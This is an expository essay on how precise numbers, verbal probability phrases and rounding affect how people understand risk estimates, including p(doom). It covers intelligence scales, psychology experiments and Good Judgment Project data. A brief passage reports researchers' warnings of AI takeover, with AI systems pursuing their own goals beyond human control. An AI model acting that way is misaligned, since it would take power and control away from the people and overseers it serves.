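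In the same paper, Zhang and Schwarz asked people to guess what a shop had paid for a DVD drive. People guessed $8.20 less than the retail price when that price was $30, but only $4.70 less when it was $29.75, a difference of 0.82 standard deviations. When a computer program had supposedly calculated the price as an average across several shops, the extra digits had no effect. Zhang and Schwarz infer that people think a speaker means to convey something by being exact, and that they ignore exactness when no person chose the number. Many of these comparisons had about 30 people or fewer in each group, so the true effects are probably smaller than those reported.

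Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer studied how people judge a speaker who gives an exact figure. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, participants judged people who answered a question with "2,611 miles" to be more confident than people who answered "2,600 miles". Another 163 people played a price-guessing game with suggestions from an audience, and preferred to take further advice from people who had suggested figures like "$63" than from those who had suggested figures like "$60". The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* points out that a charlatan could exploit this, because exact figures affect how confident an adviser seems but not what the adviser knows.

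People have reason to use this cue. Welsh, Navarro and Begg analysed estimates that people gave under uncertainty, and found that those with more significant figures tended to be more accurate and to come from more confident people. The number of significant figures also gave information that people's own confidence ratings did not. Someone who gives five digits regardless of how much they know misleads listeners because most people don't do this.

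*Imprecise personae* reports that people interpret the same description more exactly when the speaker seems nerdy than when the speaker seems relaxed. If this extends to probabilities, the public may take "10%" from an AI researcher to be more exact than "10%" from a talk-show host, even if both are guessing.

### Words and percentages in front of officials

Intelligence agencies have often defended vague language by arguing that numbers sound too scientific. US intelligence officials wrote in a 2007 estimate that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this concern with 407 national security officials attending two military education programmes and another 3,017 people online. Most of the officials were US officers at about the rank of colonel, and the rest were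 foreign officers and civilians from the intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies.

In one experiment, people judged proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to a local force fighting insurgents. In one version of the hostage story, analysts think it "likely" that Islamic State is holding three American aid workers in a compound in Syria. If they are there, special forces will "very likely" bring them out alive, and the raid is "unlikely" to hurt civilians. Other participants, chosen at random, read 65%, 80% and 35% instead. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for the raid and their support for waiting for more information.

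Numbers made people less ready to act and more willing to wait, whereas an illusion of rigour should have done the opposite. Among 199 officials who read only this story, average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Online participants judged all three proposals, and numbers lowered their support for action by 0.45 points on average. Among the other 208 officials, who also judged all three, numbers lowered support for this version of the raid by 0.92 points, but the drop across all the stories was only 0.10, which could be chance. Numbers also didn't consistently raise support for the most promising proposals, which they should have done if people simply gave more weight to whatever had a percentage attached.

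Some of this caution may come from the particular numbers used. Friedman and colleagues chose 35% for "unlikely" from a scale that divides 0 to 100% into seven equal parts. But an earlier review, which they use elsewhere in the paper, found that people typically take "unlikely" to mean about 16%. Participants who read "35%" may have liked the raid less because they thought it about twice as likely to hurt civilians as those who read "unlikely" did. The numbers substituted for "likely" and "very likely" were also a few points less favourable than the usual readings of those terms, 69% and 85%. So the experiment provides no evidence that numbers make officials more willing to act, but it doesn't establish that using numbers in itself makes people more cautious.

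The study also compared words only with round percentages, not with figures such as a 64.7% chance that the hostages were in the compound. In both versions of the hostage story, participants read that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information. The results therefore apply best to figures that come with such a warning, and they can't show what effect a figure would have without one.

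It is also less clear what a cautious person would do about AI. In the hostage story, caution means not sending the soldiers yet. A minister who becomes more cautious on hearing "15%" might want to delay the development of more powerful AI, or might want better evidence before restricting companies. The experiment can't settle which of these a p(doom) would encourage.

### What numbers do to the person giving them

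The critics got more support from an experiment in which people estimated probabilities themselves. Friedman and colleagues asked 208 of the officials and 1,561 online participants 35 questions about world affairs. Most had a factual answer, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014, and a few were forecasts, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would be killed or no longer living in Syria within six months. Some participants answered in percentages and others chose from seven phrases ranging from "remote" to "almost certain".

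The people who used percentages had worse Brier scores, by 14% among the officials and 11% online. They were too sure of themselves. The officials' estimates averaged 26 percentage points from 50% when they used numbers and 19 points when they used words. To make the comparison fair, the researchers converted every answer, numeric or verbal, to the average value of the corresponding phrase. This removes any benefit from finer distinctions, so the result doesn't show whether they carry information.

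Here too, the meaning of the phrases could explain part of the gap. People may reserve "remote" for tiny chances, and so look less extreme than they are. When the researchers scored the phrases by their usual meanings, the gap shrank to 6% among officials and 4% among online participants. Most of the gap came from the worst forecasters. Among participants with better-than-median scores, the difference between those who used numbers and those who used words was not statistically significant.

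Asking for a percentage may tempt some people to claim more certainty than they have. Someone who would have called catastrophe "very unlikely" might write 1% or 2%, and someone who would have called it "very likely" might write 95%. Training probably helps. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) found national security officials overwhelmingly overconfident in a study of 1,894 of them, but two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Those officials were judging questions whose answers could be checked, though, and nobody can use the same feedback to show a person that their p(doom) is too extreme.

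### From 2% to 17.42%

None of these experiments involved the chance of an AI catastrophe, so applying them to p(doom) takes some judgment. They support the first step of the objection only weakly for figures such as 10% and 15%. People with a rough idea would choose these numbers, and most listeners would probably agree that a speaker who said 15% might as well have said 14% or 16%. Katzir and Ariel's results suggest that many listeners won't think of this unprompted. But they can fail to notice that a figure is rough without believing that the speaker can distinguish 15% from 14% or 16%.

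People can also misunderstand a round figure for reasons unrelated to precision. In 2023 Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, put her p(doom) at 15% and described herself as an optimist. It is hard to know what she meant by the number, because 15% is low compared with the estimates of people who expect AI to kill everyone but far above the risk people accept in air travel. Saying "about 15%" or "between 10% and 20%" would not have made her answer easier to interpret. A listener would still need to know what she was comparing it with and what she thought a government should do about a risk of that size.

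A figure of 2% is a slightly more precise claim. A speaker with only a vague sense that the risk is small could have said 1% or 5%, so "2%" sounds more deliberate. It is also more precise in terms of odds, because moving from 2% to 3% raises the odds of catastrophe by about half, far more than moving from 15% to 16%. Someone who says "2%" but would have been equally happy with 3% has therefore left open a large relative difference in the risk, although both numbers look small.

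Decimals are where the objection is strongest. One writer published a p(doom) of 17.42% in 2026. To get it, the writer multiplied together the chances that each of eleven reasons for optimism would fail, which gave 42.22%. The writer then moved this 60% of the way towards 0.88%, an estimate from superforecasters, people selected for outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions:

0.88 + 0.4 × (42.22 − 0.88) = 17.42

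The writer admits that the 60% weight behind the 17.42% figure is largely arbitrary. A weight of 50% would have given 21.55%, and 70% would have given 13.28%. Even if every other number in the calculation were perfect, the last digit of 17.42% would be meaningful only if the weight were right to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. A year earlier the writer's figure was 3.38%, and most of the increase came from a change in how the numbers were combined, not from news about AI.

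The decimals let readers check the sum, and they may do less harm than critics fear. Readers who see that 17.42% is the output of a calculation might ignore the extra digits, as Zhang and Schwarz's participants did with the computer's price. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* notes that people may take a precise probability as a sign of expertise unless the precision seems unwarranted, and two decimal places in an estimate of AI catastrophe will seem unwarranted to many. False precision misleads the readers who trust the writer and assume there is a method good enough to produce such a figure. A well-known AI researcher would have many more of these readers than an anonymous blogger.

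*Confidence confusion* describes the dilemma of someone whose best estimate is 31.5%. If they say 31.5%, they mislead people about how confident they are, but if they round to 30%, they mislead people about their best estimate. The choice is easy for 17.42%, because rounding to 17% changes the odds by only 3%, far less than a different weight would.

The writer did warn readers of low confidence in the figure and wide margins of error on both sides. Whether such warnings work depends partly on where they appear. A single word next to the number can greatly change what readers infer, as "about" did for the marbles, though 68% of Katzir and Ariel's participants still agreed that someone who said "about 30" had said there were 30. A separate sentence explaining that the number is a guess should also help, because exactness impressed Zhang and Schwarz's participants only when they thought the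 speaker could know. But Friedman and colleagues gave their warning to everyone who read about the hostages, so they could not measure its effect. A warning in a separate sentence is also easy to leave out of a quotation. A paraphrase can drop even a one-character qualification, as Shendruk's did with Hubinger's ">10%".

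## What happens when words replace numbers

People who raise the objection usually recommend using words instead of numbers, as governments have done for decades. In 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, to assess a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker et al., 2018) recounts that the Chiefs agreed among themselves on about a 30% chance of success, but told Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, later explained that they had expected people to take "a fair chance" to mean "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable and approved the invasion, which failed within days.

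Gray came to believe that his vague wording had enabled a strategic blunder, and Kennedy resented not having had a clearer warning. Both were judging with hindsight, and nobody knows whether Kennedy would have stopped a plan with a 30% chance of success. The misunderstanding is less doubtful. Kennedy could hardly have read "30%" as better than even odds, although writing the number would not have given the Chiefs better grounds for their judgment.

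### Kent and the poets

Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA's Board of National Estimates, had run into the same problem ten years earlier. In March 1951 the board approved an estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union's satellites "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

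Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the vocabulary. They began by attaching odds to eleven phrases, but soon decided that this was a mistake. Their intelligence was too inexact to justify such sharp distinctions, and readers would not have recovered them from the phrases anyway. So Kent accepted a version of the false-precision objection, though he thought the cure was fewer categories. The second chart had five:

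- "almost certain": 93%, give or take 6 points
- "probable": 75%, give or take 12
- "chances about even": 50%, give or take 10
- "probably not": 30%, give or take 10
- "almost certainly not": 7%, give or take 5

A p(doom) of 2% barely fits on this chart, at the bottom of "almost certainly not". A p(doom) of 15% has no term, because it falls in a gap between 12% and 20%. Kent noticed a related problem at 30%, where a writer who calls an important event "improbable" will probably sound more dismissive than they mean to.

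Kent called the colleagues who resisted his chart "poets", and his own side "mathematicians". Heard (2019), reviewing *War and Chance*, says the poets believed that uncertain judgments need the full resources of the English language. They wanted to keep phrases such as "may well" and "distinctly possible" for cases where the evidence could not support even "probably". Kent thought these phrases let a writer hint at odds without taking responsibility for them. One poet replied that Kent was using artificial definitions to give language a "bogus precision". The poet was objecting to a list of five phrases, and critics now make the same complaint about p(doom).

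The poets' best argument was that many readers are poets too, and will miss the exact meaning of a term however carefully the writer chose it. Kent wrote, "I realize the truth in the above; I am not reconciled; I deplore it". Wark's survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's essay, found general agreement on what "probable" and some of its equivalents meant, but much disagreement about other terms.

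Kent also proposed that writers call an event "possible" when nobody can estimate its odds, without adding "serious", "distinct" or "barely". Critics who think there is no basis for any p(doom) could follow this rule by saying only that AI may cause human extinction.

### Official scales

The agencies never adopted Kent's chart as a common glossary, but they have had official vocabularies since. The current one comes from ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. An analyst who states a likelihood in words must use one of these terms:

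| Term | Alternative | Range | Where the two examples fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% | 2% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% | 15% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% | |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% | |
| likely | probable | 55–80% | |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% | |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% | |

Someone whose p(doom) is 2% would therefore have to use a different term from someone whose p(doom) is 15%. A critic who recommends these words in place of percentages has already accepted that the difference is meaningful. The table isn't evidence that anybody can make the distinction for AI, though, since a directive can set the boundaries between terms anywhere.

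The scale merges 15% and 16%, as critics of false precision would want. It also merges 6% and 19%, although the odds at 19% are more than three and a half times those at 6%. A large forecasting tournament has made it possible to test whether forecasters lose accuracy when they round to terms this broad.

Other organisations give the same words different probability ranges. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) sets out the scales of the IPCC (the United Nations' climate science panel), NATO and the European Food Safety Authority. All three call a 15% chance "unlikely", whereas a US intelligence analyst must call it "very unlikely". For the IPCC, "very unlikely" means less than 10%, so a climate scientist who read the analyst's report with that scale in mind would think the chance was below 10%.

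The IPCC's terms also overlap. "Unlikely" covers 0 to 33%, so a 2% chance is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Two people who put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and 15% could both truthfully call it "unlikely", though a careful author would use the narrower term for 2%.

Even in intelligence reports, writers often ignore the official terms for likelihood. A 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election included a seven-step scale of these terms, but Friedman, Baker and colleagues point out that its key judgments used none of them. Instead, the CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Confidence is supposed to describe how good the basis for a judgment is, not how likely the judgment is to be true. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and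 a likelihood in the same sentence, to keep readers from confusing them. But a reader who sees only "moderate confidence" will probably still treat it as a likelihood.

### Whether readers understand the terms

Psychologists call words like "unlikely" verbal probability expressions. Several researchers, including Ruth Beyth-Marom in 1982, asked people to translate them into numbers. Teigen reviewed these studies and reports that groups agree reasonably well on average, but individuals differ widely, and more than most people realise. In one study, readers translated "not certain" as anything from 5% to 70%.

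People may fail to notice these differences because each person is fairly consistent. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example of two people who could talk for years without discovering that "likely" always means at least a 50% chance to one and at least 75% to the other. Some studies suggest that people are less consistent than this, and that the same person may interpret a phrase differently in another context. Even weather forecasters trained to attach particular numbers to particular phrases varied as much as anyone else when the context changed.

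An obvious remedy is to publish a key that gives the probability range for each term. David Budescu and colleagues gave people eight sentences from IPCC reports, such as one calling it "very likely" that heat waves would become more frequent, and asked what probability the authors meant. One group could click on a link to the IPCC's key, and the other saw the official range in brackets after each term. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that answers were consistent with the official meaning 27% of the time with the link and 40% with the brackets. People opened the link only about one time in eight, so the first group was mostly reading the words alone.

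The IPCC's scale may partly explain these low figures. Readers could reasonably think that "likely" stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins, when officially it runs up to 100%. Wintle and colleagues therefore ran a similar experiment with the US intelligence scale, whose ranges don't overlap. Their 924 participants, just over half of them Australian, read eight sentences from real intelligence reports. For each sentence, they gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writer meant.

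The researchers then compared each person's range with the official one. They divided the part the two ranges shared by the whole span they covered together. Someone who took "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15%, for example, shared 10 points with the official 5% to 20%, out of a total span of 19:

(15 − 5) / (20 − 1) = 52.6%

The average overlap was 32% for people who saw only the words and 66% for people who saw the range in brackets. A link to the table, or a box that appeared when the reader moved the mouse over the term, made no substantial difference. People had the most trouble with "unlikely", followed by "very unlikely", the terms someone with a p(doom) of 15% would need.

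This measure understates how well readers understood the terms. Someone who took "very unlikely" to mean 10% to 15% would be within the official range but would score only 33%, because their range was narrower. So an average of 32% doesn't mean that two-thirds of people misunderstood. The comparison between formats is more reliable, because the researchers assigned people to formats at random and scored everyone the same way. It also counts against replacing numbers with words, since the only format that clearly helped was the one that included numbers in the sentence.

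When a speaker gives both a word and a number, the order may matter. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues that compared "unlikely", "20% chance", "unlikely [20% chance]" and "20% chance [unlikely]". When "unlikely" came first or stood alone, people tended to think of outcomes at the end of the possible range or beyond it. When the number came first and the word second, their answers were spread fairly evenly around the correct one. With the number alone, most answers were below the correct one. Earlier work had found that people often use "unlikely" for things that never happen. "Extinction is unlikely, perhaps 15%" may therefore reassure people more than "a 15% chance of extinction, which is unlikely".

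### What speakers want and what listeners want

According to Teigen, speakers generally prefer to express chances in words, but listeners prefer to receive them as numbers. Psychologists call this the communication preference paradox, after work by Erev and Cohen. Speakers probably prefer words because they are easier to find than numbers and harder to prove wrong, while listeners want numbers because they have to decide what to do. Kent saw both preferences at the CIA, where analysts used "serious possibility" to avoid committing themselves, while officials demanded figures for things that nobody could know. If an analyst refused, the official would threaten to ask someone less qualified.

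The dispute over p(doom) partly reverses these roles. Researchers volunteer percentages, and their critics in the audience ask for words. Teigen mentions Juanchich and Sirota's finding that the preference for numbers is weaker when people know a probability only imprecisely. This may explain the reversal, since the critics may think that nobody knows the probability of AI catastrophe well enough to give a number.

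An intelligence practitioner argues in The Cipher Brief that analysts say "likely" because it works better than a percentage. The writer has sat through debates about whether to call something "likely" or "very likely" when "likely" would have been enough for the customer. That may often be true. But after saying that analysts are "quite unlikely" to use the official scale, the writer uses a number to explain the phrase, adding in parentheses that it means less than 30% of the time.

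Words also convey things that a bare percentage can't, such as direction. If two people both have a credence of 15%, one can say "there is a real chance of catastrophe" and the other "catastrophe is doubtful" without either of them lying. The first phrase draws attention to the event and the second to its absence, as *Probability expression for changeable and changeless uncertainties* explains. Listeners can learn from the choice of phrase what the speaker thinks is important. They couldn't learn this from Lina Khan's 15%, so she had to add that she was an optimist. Speakers can also use direction to push people towards a conclusion without changing their own estimate.

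In three studies in the same paper, people associated words with uncertainties that could change and numbers with uncertainties that could not. This is a good reason for someone warning about AI to be careful with percentages. The risk depends heavily on what companies and governments do, but a listener who hears "15%" may think it is fixed, like the odds on a roulette wheel. The studies used implicit tests of association, though, so they don't show that anyone who heard a p(doom) became more fatalistic.

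Words can also signal weak evidence. Budescu and Wallsten proposed that the precision of an estimate should match how uncertain the outcome is, and that people who give exact figures for things nobody can calculate will lose credibility. By that rule, "15%" is too exact for the risk of extinction by AI, and a phrase would be better. But a listener can't tell from a vague phrase whether the speaker has poor evidence, hasn't thought about the question or is being tactful. Doctors sometimes tell a patient that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they believe it probably is. Patients often see through this, but those who take the word literally will underestimate their danger.

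### "A high risk of an AI takeover"

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (training AI models on people's ratings of their answers), joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026 and gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November. He opened by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", and said this was his most important sentence. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him explaining that in a takeover, AI systems would be pursuing their own goals and running the world, and people would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

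Christiano defined "takeover" carefully, but found it harder to say what he meant by "high". According to Wells, Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow it down, making the real chance lower, but said it would still be "exceptionally high".

Journalists reported different parts of this. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes the sentence about a high risk but not the coin flip. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reports Christiano as suggesting that AI may try to take over within three years. That claim is weaker because "may" gives no odds and an attempt can fail. Dellinger (2026), in a Gizmodo report on the lectures, includes the coin flip and its condition, and jokes that a responsible company would keep the risk closer to a dice roll.

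Christiano had given numbers two months earlier. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, which he estimated in a footnote at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. A week after the lectures, he told an interviewer that the risk was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and that it would be significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

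Somebody who heard only "a high risk within three years" could reasonably take it to mean any of these:

- 1% or 2%, if they judge it by the risks they accept from a plane or a drug
- 15%, if they remember the footnote from September
- about 17%, if they take the dice roll literally
- at least 27%, if they start from 10% for the first year and assume that the next two will be no safer (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271)
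- about 50%, if they heard about the coin flip but not its condition
- 80% or more, if they equate "high risk" with "highly probable" on the US intelligence scale

This list shows what the wording allows, but nobody has surveyed the audience to find out what people believed. The list's range is wider than the spread Kent found among colleagues who had written "serious possibility" themselves.

Readers who see only words can miss that two writers agree on the numbers, partly because "risk" mixes how likely something is with how bad it would be. Under the official US scale, an analyst who agreed with Christiano's September figures would have had to write that there was "almost no chance" of losing control within a year, and that it was "very unlikely" within three. Christiano called the same figures a meaningful risk. Both descriptions are defensible, since a 4% chance is low for most purposes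 but appalling for loss of control.

The words also make it hard to tell how far Christiano changed his mind. Going from "meaningful" to "high" suggests that he had become more worried, but he could have moved from 15% to 20% or to 45%. The numbers are also ambiguous. His September figure for one year, 4%, is closer to 10% than to 1% on a ratio scale, so it would also pass as "more like 10%", but by subtraction it is closer to 1%. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the remark correctly, but its headline presents a rough comparison as an estimate.

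So a number can become more exact when somebody repeats it, but it doesn't always lose its caveats. Christiano's footnote explained that his figures expressed subjective beliefs and that he had no model producing precise or stable estimates. Dellinger included that explanation when he repeated the 4% and the 15%. Kent recalls that CIA analysts once had to publish tables showing how a foreign country might divide up a nuclear stockpile among weapons that did not yet exist. They printed a warning in red across the tables in case anyone separated them from the written warnings.

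### Vagueness and disagreement

A vague phrase can faithfully report a vague belief. If Christiano had no settled view about whether the three-year risk was nearer 20% or 40%, "high" was honest, and a single figure would have hidden his doubt. But the phrase conveys his belief only if listeners infer roughly the range he had in mind, and the experiments suggest that they more often substitute their own.

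People who use the same phrase can disagree without knowing it. In spring 2011 the CIA told President Obama that there was a "strong possibility" that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015) reports that when Obama pressed for something clearer, Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60% and another CIA official said 95%. When Obama asked them to explain the difference, Morell said that counterterrorism officials had grown confident from their recent successes, while he remembered how wrong the agency had been about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction and distrusted circumstantial evidence.

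That conversation is a good model for two people who put p(doom) at 15% and 2%. Their figures may be rough, but the gap gives others a reason to ask why they differ, and the answer can be examined even if the figures can't. The phrase "strong possibility" had given Obama no reason to ask. The same problem arose when Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reviewed new research on AI progress in autumn 2026 and wrote that he was "very worried" that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, saw "a very real possibility (maybe 20%)" that within a year misaligned AI would have made normal life impossible. Readers can ask Shlegeris why he said 20% and not 5%, but they can't tell from "very worried" whether Lifland agrees with him.

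Obama's advisers reportedly gave him estimates ranging from 35% to 95%, and he wondered whether such figures disguised uncertainty instead of giving him more useful information. He had a point about each figure on its own, since "95%" didn't indicate how shaky the evidence was. But the spread between the estimates showed him a disagreement that the agreed phrase had hidden.

Groups sometimes want wording vague enough to hide their disagreements. Analysts with a deadline can sign a joint report more quickly if nobody has to choose between 60% and 95%, and the same goes for researchers signing a public statement about extinction. Friedman, Baker and colleagues accept that slower agreement is a real drawback of asking for numbers. Whether numbers are worth that drawback depends partly on how much of the difference between people's numbers reflects knowledge and how much is noise.

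## Whether fine distinctions make geopolitical forecasts more accurate

Many intelligence professionals have assumed that fine differences between probability estimates are mostly noise. Mark Lowenthal warned in a leading textbook on intelligence that numeric probabilities risk conveying "a degree of precision that does not exist". He asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". Officials writing for the National Intelligence Council, which produces the US agencies' joint estimates, feared in 2007 that numbers would imply too much rigour. Friedman and colleagues cite both in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, but could find nobody who had tested the claim.

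Researchers took forecasts that people had given as percentages and rounded them until they were only as precise as words like "likely". If small differences between percentages reflect knowledge, the rounded forecasts should score worse than the originals.

### What rounding does to a score

Suppose an event has a true chance p, meaning that a share p of events like it will happen, and a forecaster gives it a probability q. The forecast's Brier score is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. Weighting these by their chances gives the expected score:

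p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right, p(1 − p), comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second comes from the forecaster's error. Someone who says 90% about events that happen 60% of the time has an expected score of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, where 0.09 is the penalty for being off by 30 percentage points.

To round a set of forecasts, you divide the scale from 0 to 100% into segments, called bins, and replace each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. A perfect forecaster always gives the true chance, so the error term is zero before rounding. After rounding, it equals the squared distance from the true chance to the midpoint. If the true chances are spread evenly across a bin of width w, that distance ranges from zero to w/2, and its square, which is the accuracy lost to rounding, averages w²/12.

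| Bins | Width | Average rounding cost | Increase in a perfect forecaster's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 points | 0.021 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 33.3 points | 0.009 | 5.6% |
| 7 | 14.3 points | 0.0017 | 1.0% |
| one-point steps | 1 point | 0.000008 | 0.005% |

The last column assumes that true chances are spread evenly over the scale, which gives a perfect forecaster an average score of about 0.167. The penalty for rounding grows with the square of the bin width, so the first few distinctions bring nearly all the benefit. Going from two bins to seven improves the perfect forecaster's score by 0.019, and going from seven bins to whole percentages improves it by only another 0.0017. The average penalty is larger when many chances are close to 0 or 100%, because they fall at the outer edge of a bin, where the penalty is three times the average.

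Rounding can improve an imperfect forecaster's score. An example is Overprecise Omar, the invented forecaster whose figures are noise within any ten-point range. Suppose 15% of the events he puts between 10% and 20% happen, whichever figure he gave. Rounding all these forecasts to 15% lowers his average squared error by 0.1²/12, or about 0.0008. The same rounding would raise a perfect forecaster's average squared error by exactly that amount.

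Most people are somewhere in between. Suppose that for every point by which a forecaster's figure rises within a bin, the true chance rises by b points on average. If the events in that bin happen at the midpoint rate overall, rounding changes the average score by

(2b − 1) × w²/12

Rounding therefore makes the score worse only if b is more than one half. If the events a forecaster rates at 20% happen four percentage points more often than those they rate at 10%, the forecaster would still score slightly better by calling them all 15%. So forecasters can fail this test even when their fine distinctions reflect real differences in likelihood.

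Rounding can also make overconfident forecasters more accurate. If someone gives a 2% chance to events that happen 10% of the time, rounding to the midpoint of the nearest of seven equal bins changes the 2% to 7.1%. The error falls from eight percentage points to about three, and the squared error from 0.0064 to 0.0008.

### The Good Judgment Project

The forecasts that Friedman and colleagues rounded came from a series of tournaments that began in 2011. IARPA, a research agency serving the US intelligence community, sponsored five university-based groups to compete at forecasting world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the winning entry, the Good Judgment Project. Its volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012, and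 could change them until the question closed. They received a flat payment regardless of accuracy, but leader boards displayed the best scores.

The organisers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and also randomised whether they received about 45 minutes of training in probability. The training covered reference classes and common errors such as overconfidence. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that it improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over four years of tournaments.

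After each year, the top 2% of forecasters became superforecasters and worked together in elite teams. If they had merely been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average the next year, but Mellers and colleagues found no sign of this. The superforecasters also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

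Forecasts were well calibrated overall but somewhat overconfident, especially at the extreme. Forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of a question's open period were right only about 70% of the time, so rounding could correct some errors.

In one question, forecasters estimated the chance that a clash involving government forces would kill someone in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the usual frequency of such clashes, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored worse on this question than untrained people working alone. Rounding the teams' low forecasts up would have improved their scores, but a single question doesn't show that they should have been less confident.

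### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015. They rounded them in four ways, each matching a way in which intelligence agencies express uncertainty:

- two bins, for phrases like "we assess", which tell the reader only that a judgment is probably true
- three bins, for low, moderate and high confidence
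- seven equal bins, for the word scale that the National Intelligence Council used
- seven unequal bins, for ODNI's current official scale

With three bins, for example, the researchers rounded every forecast above 67% to 83.3%. They then calculated the percentage by which rounding worsened each group's Brier score on each question. A rise from 0.160 to 0.200 would be a 25% increase. They treated the data as 380 observations, one per question, because forecasts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

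The table gives the mean for each group, with the median in brackets.

| Group | Original Brier score | Official scale | 7 equal bins | 3 bins | 2 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 (0.121) | 0.7% (0.9%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 (0.162) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained groups | 0.136 (0.100) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
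| Superforecasters | 0.093 (0.032) | 6.1% (1.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Every group lost accuracy under every scheme, and the better forecasters lost more. The case against the coarsest language is strong, since replacing percentages with three confidence levels reduced the full group's accuracy by 11.8% on average, slightly more than the largest gain from an hour of training.

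The case against the official scale is weaker, because the average loss of 0.7% is equivalent to a score going from 0.153 to 0.154. But in a 2015 draft based on the first 288 questions, Friedman and colleagues found that the official scale made forecasts worse on 72% of questions. Seven equal bins did so on 68%, and each of the two coarser schemes on 86%. So an agency that replaced ordinary forecasters' percentages with the official terms would lose a little accuracy on most questions, if readers took each term to mean its midpoint. The experiments on readers suggest they seldom do.

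The superforecasters' percentages look alarming because their original scores were so small. Rounding to three bins moves no forecast by more than a sixth of the scale, so it worsens a well-calibrated forecaster's expected score by at most (1/6)², or 0.028. That would raise an average of 0.093 to about 0.12. A 236% increase would raise it to 0.31, which is worse than the score for answering 50% to every question.

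The researchers got 236% by calculating a percentage change for each question and then averaging, so questions on which superforecasters were almost perfect dominate the result. If a superforecaster gives 1% to something that doesn't happen, the score is 0.0001. Rounding to three bins changes the 1% to 16.7% and the score to 0.028, an increase of nearly 28,000%. The medians are a better guide to a typical question, and they show that rounding worsened the superforecasters' score by about half. Even a small loss on the Brier scale can matter to someone using the forecast, since a 1% risk and a one-in-six risk usually call for different decisions.

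The two odds in Lowenthal's question, 6-in-10 and 7-in-10, fall in the same one of the seven equal bins (57% to 71%). Treating every forecast in that bin as 64% made the full group's scores 2.3% worse on average and the superforecasters' 7.0% worse. So the difference between 60% and 70% does reflect some knowledge, though not much for an ordinary forecaster.

### Low probabilities

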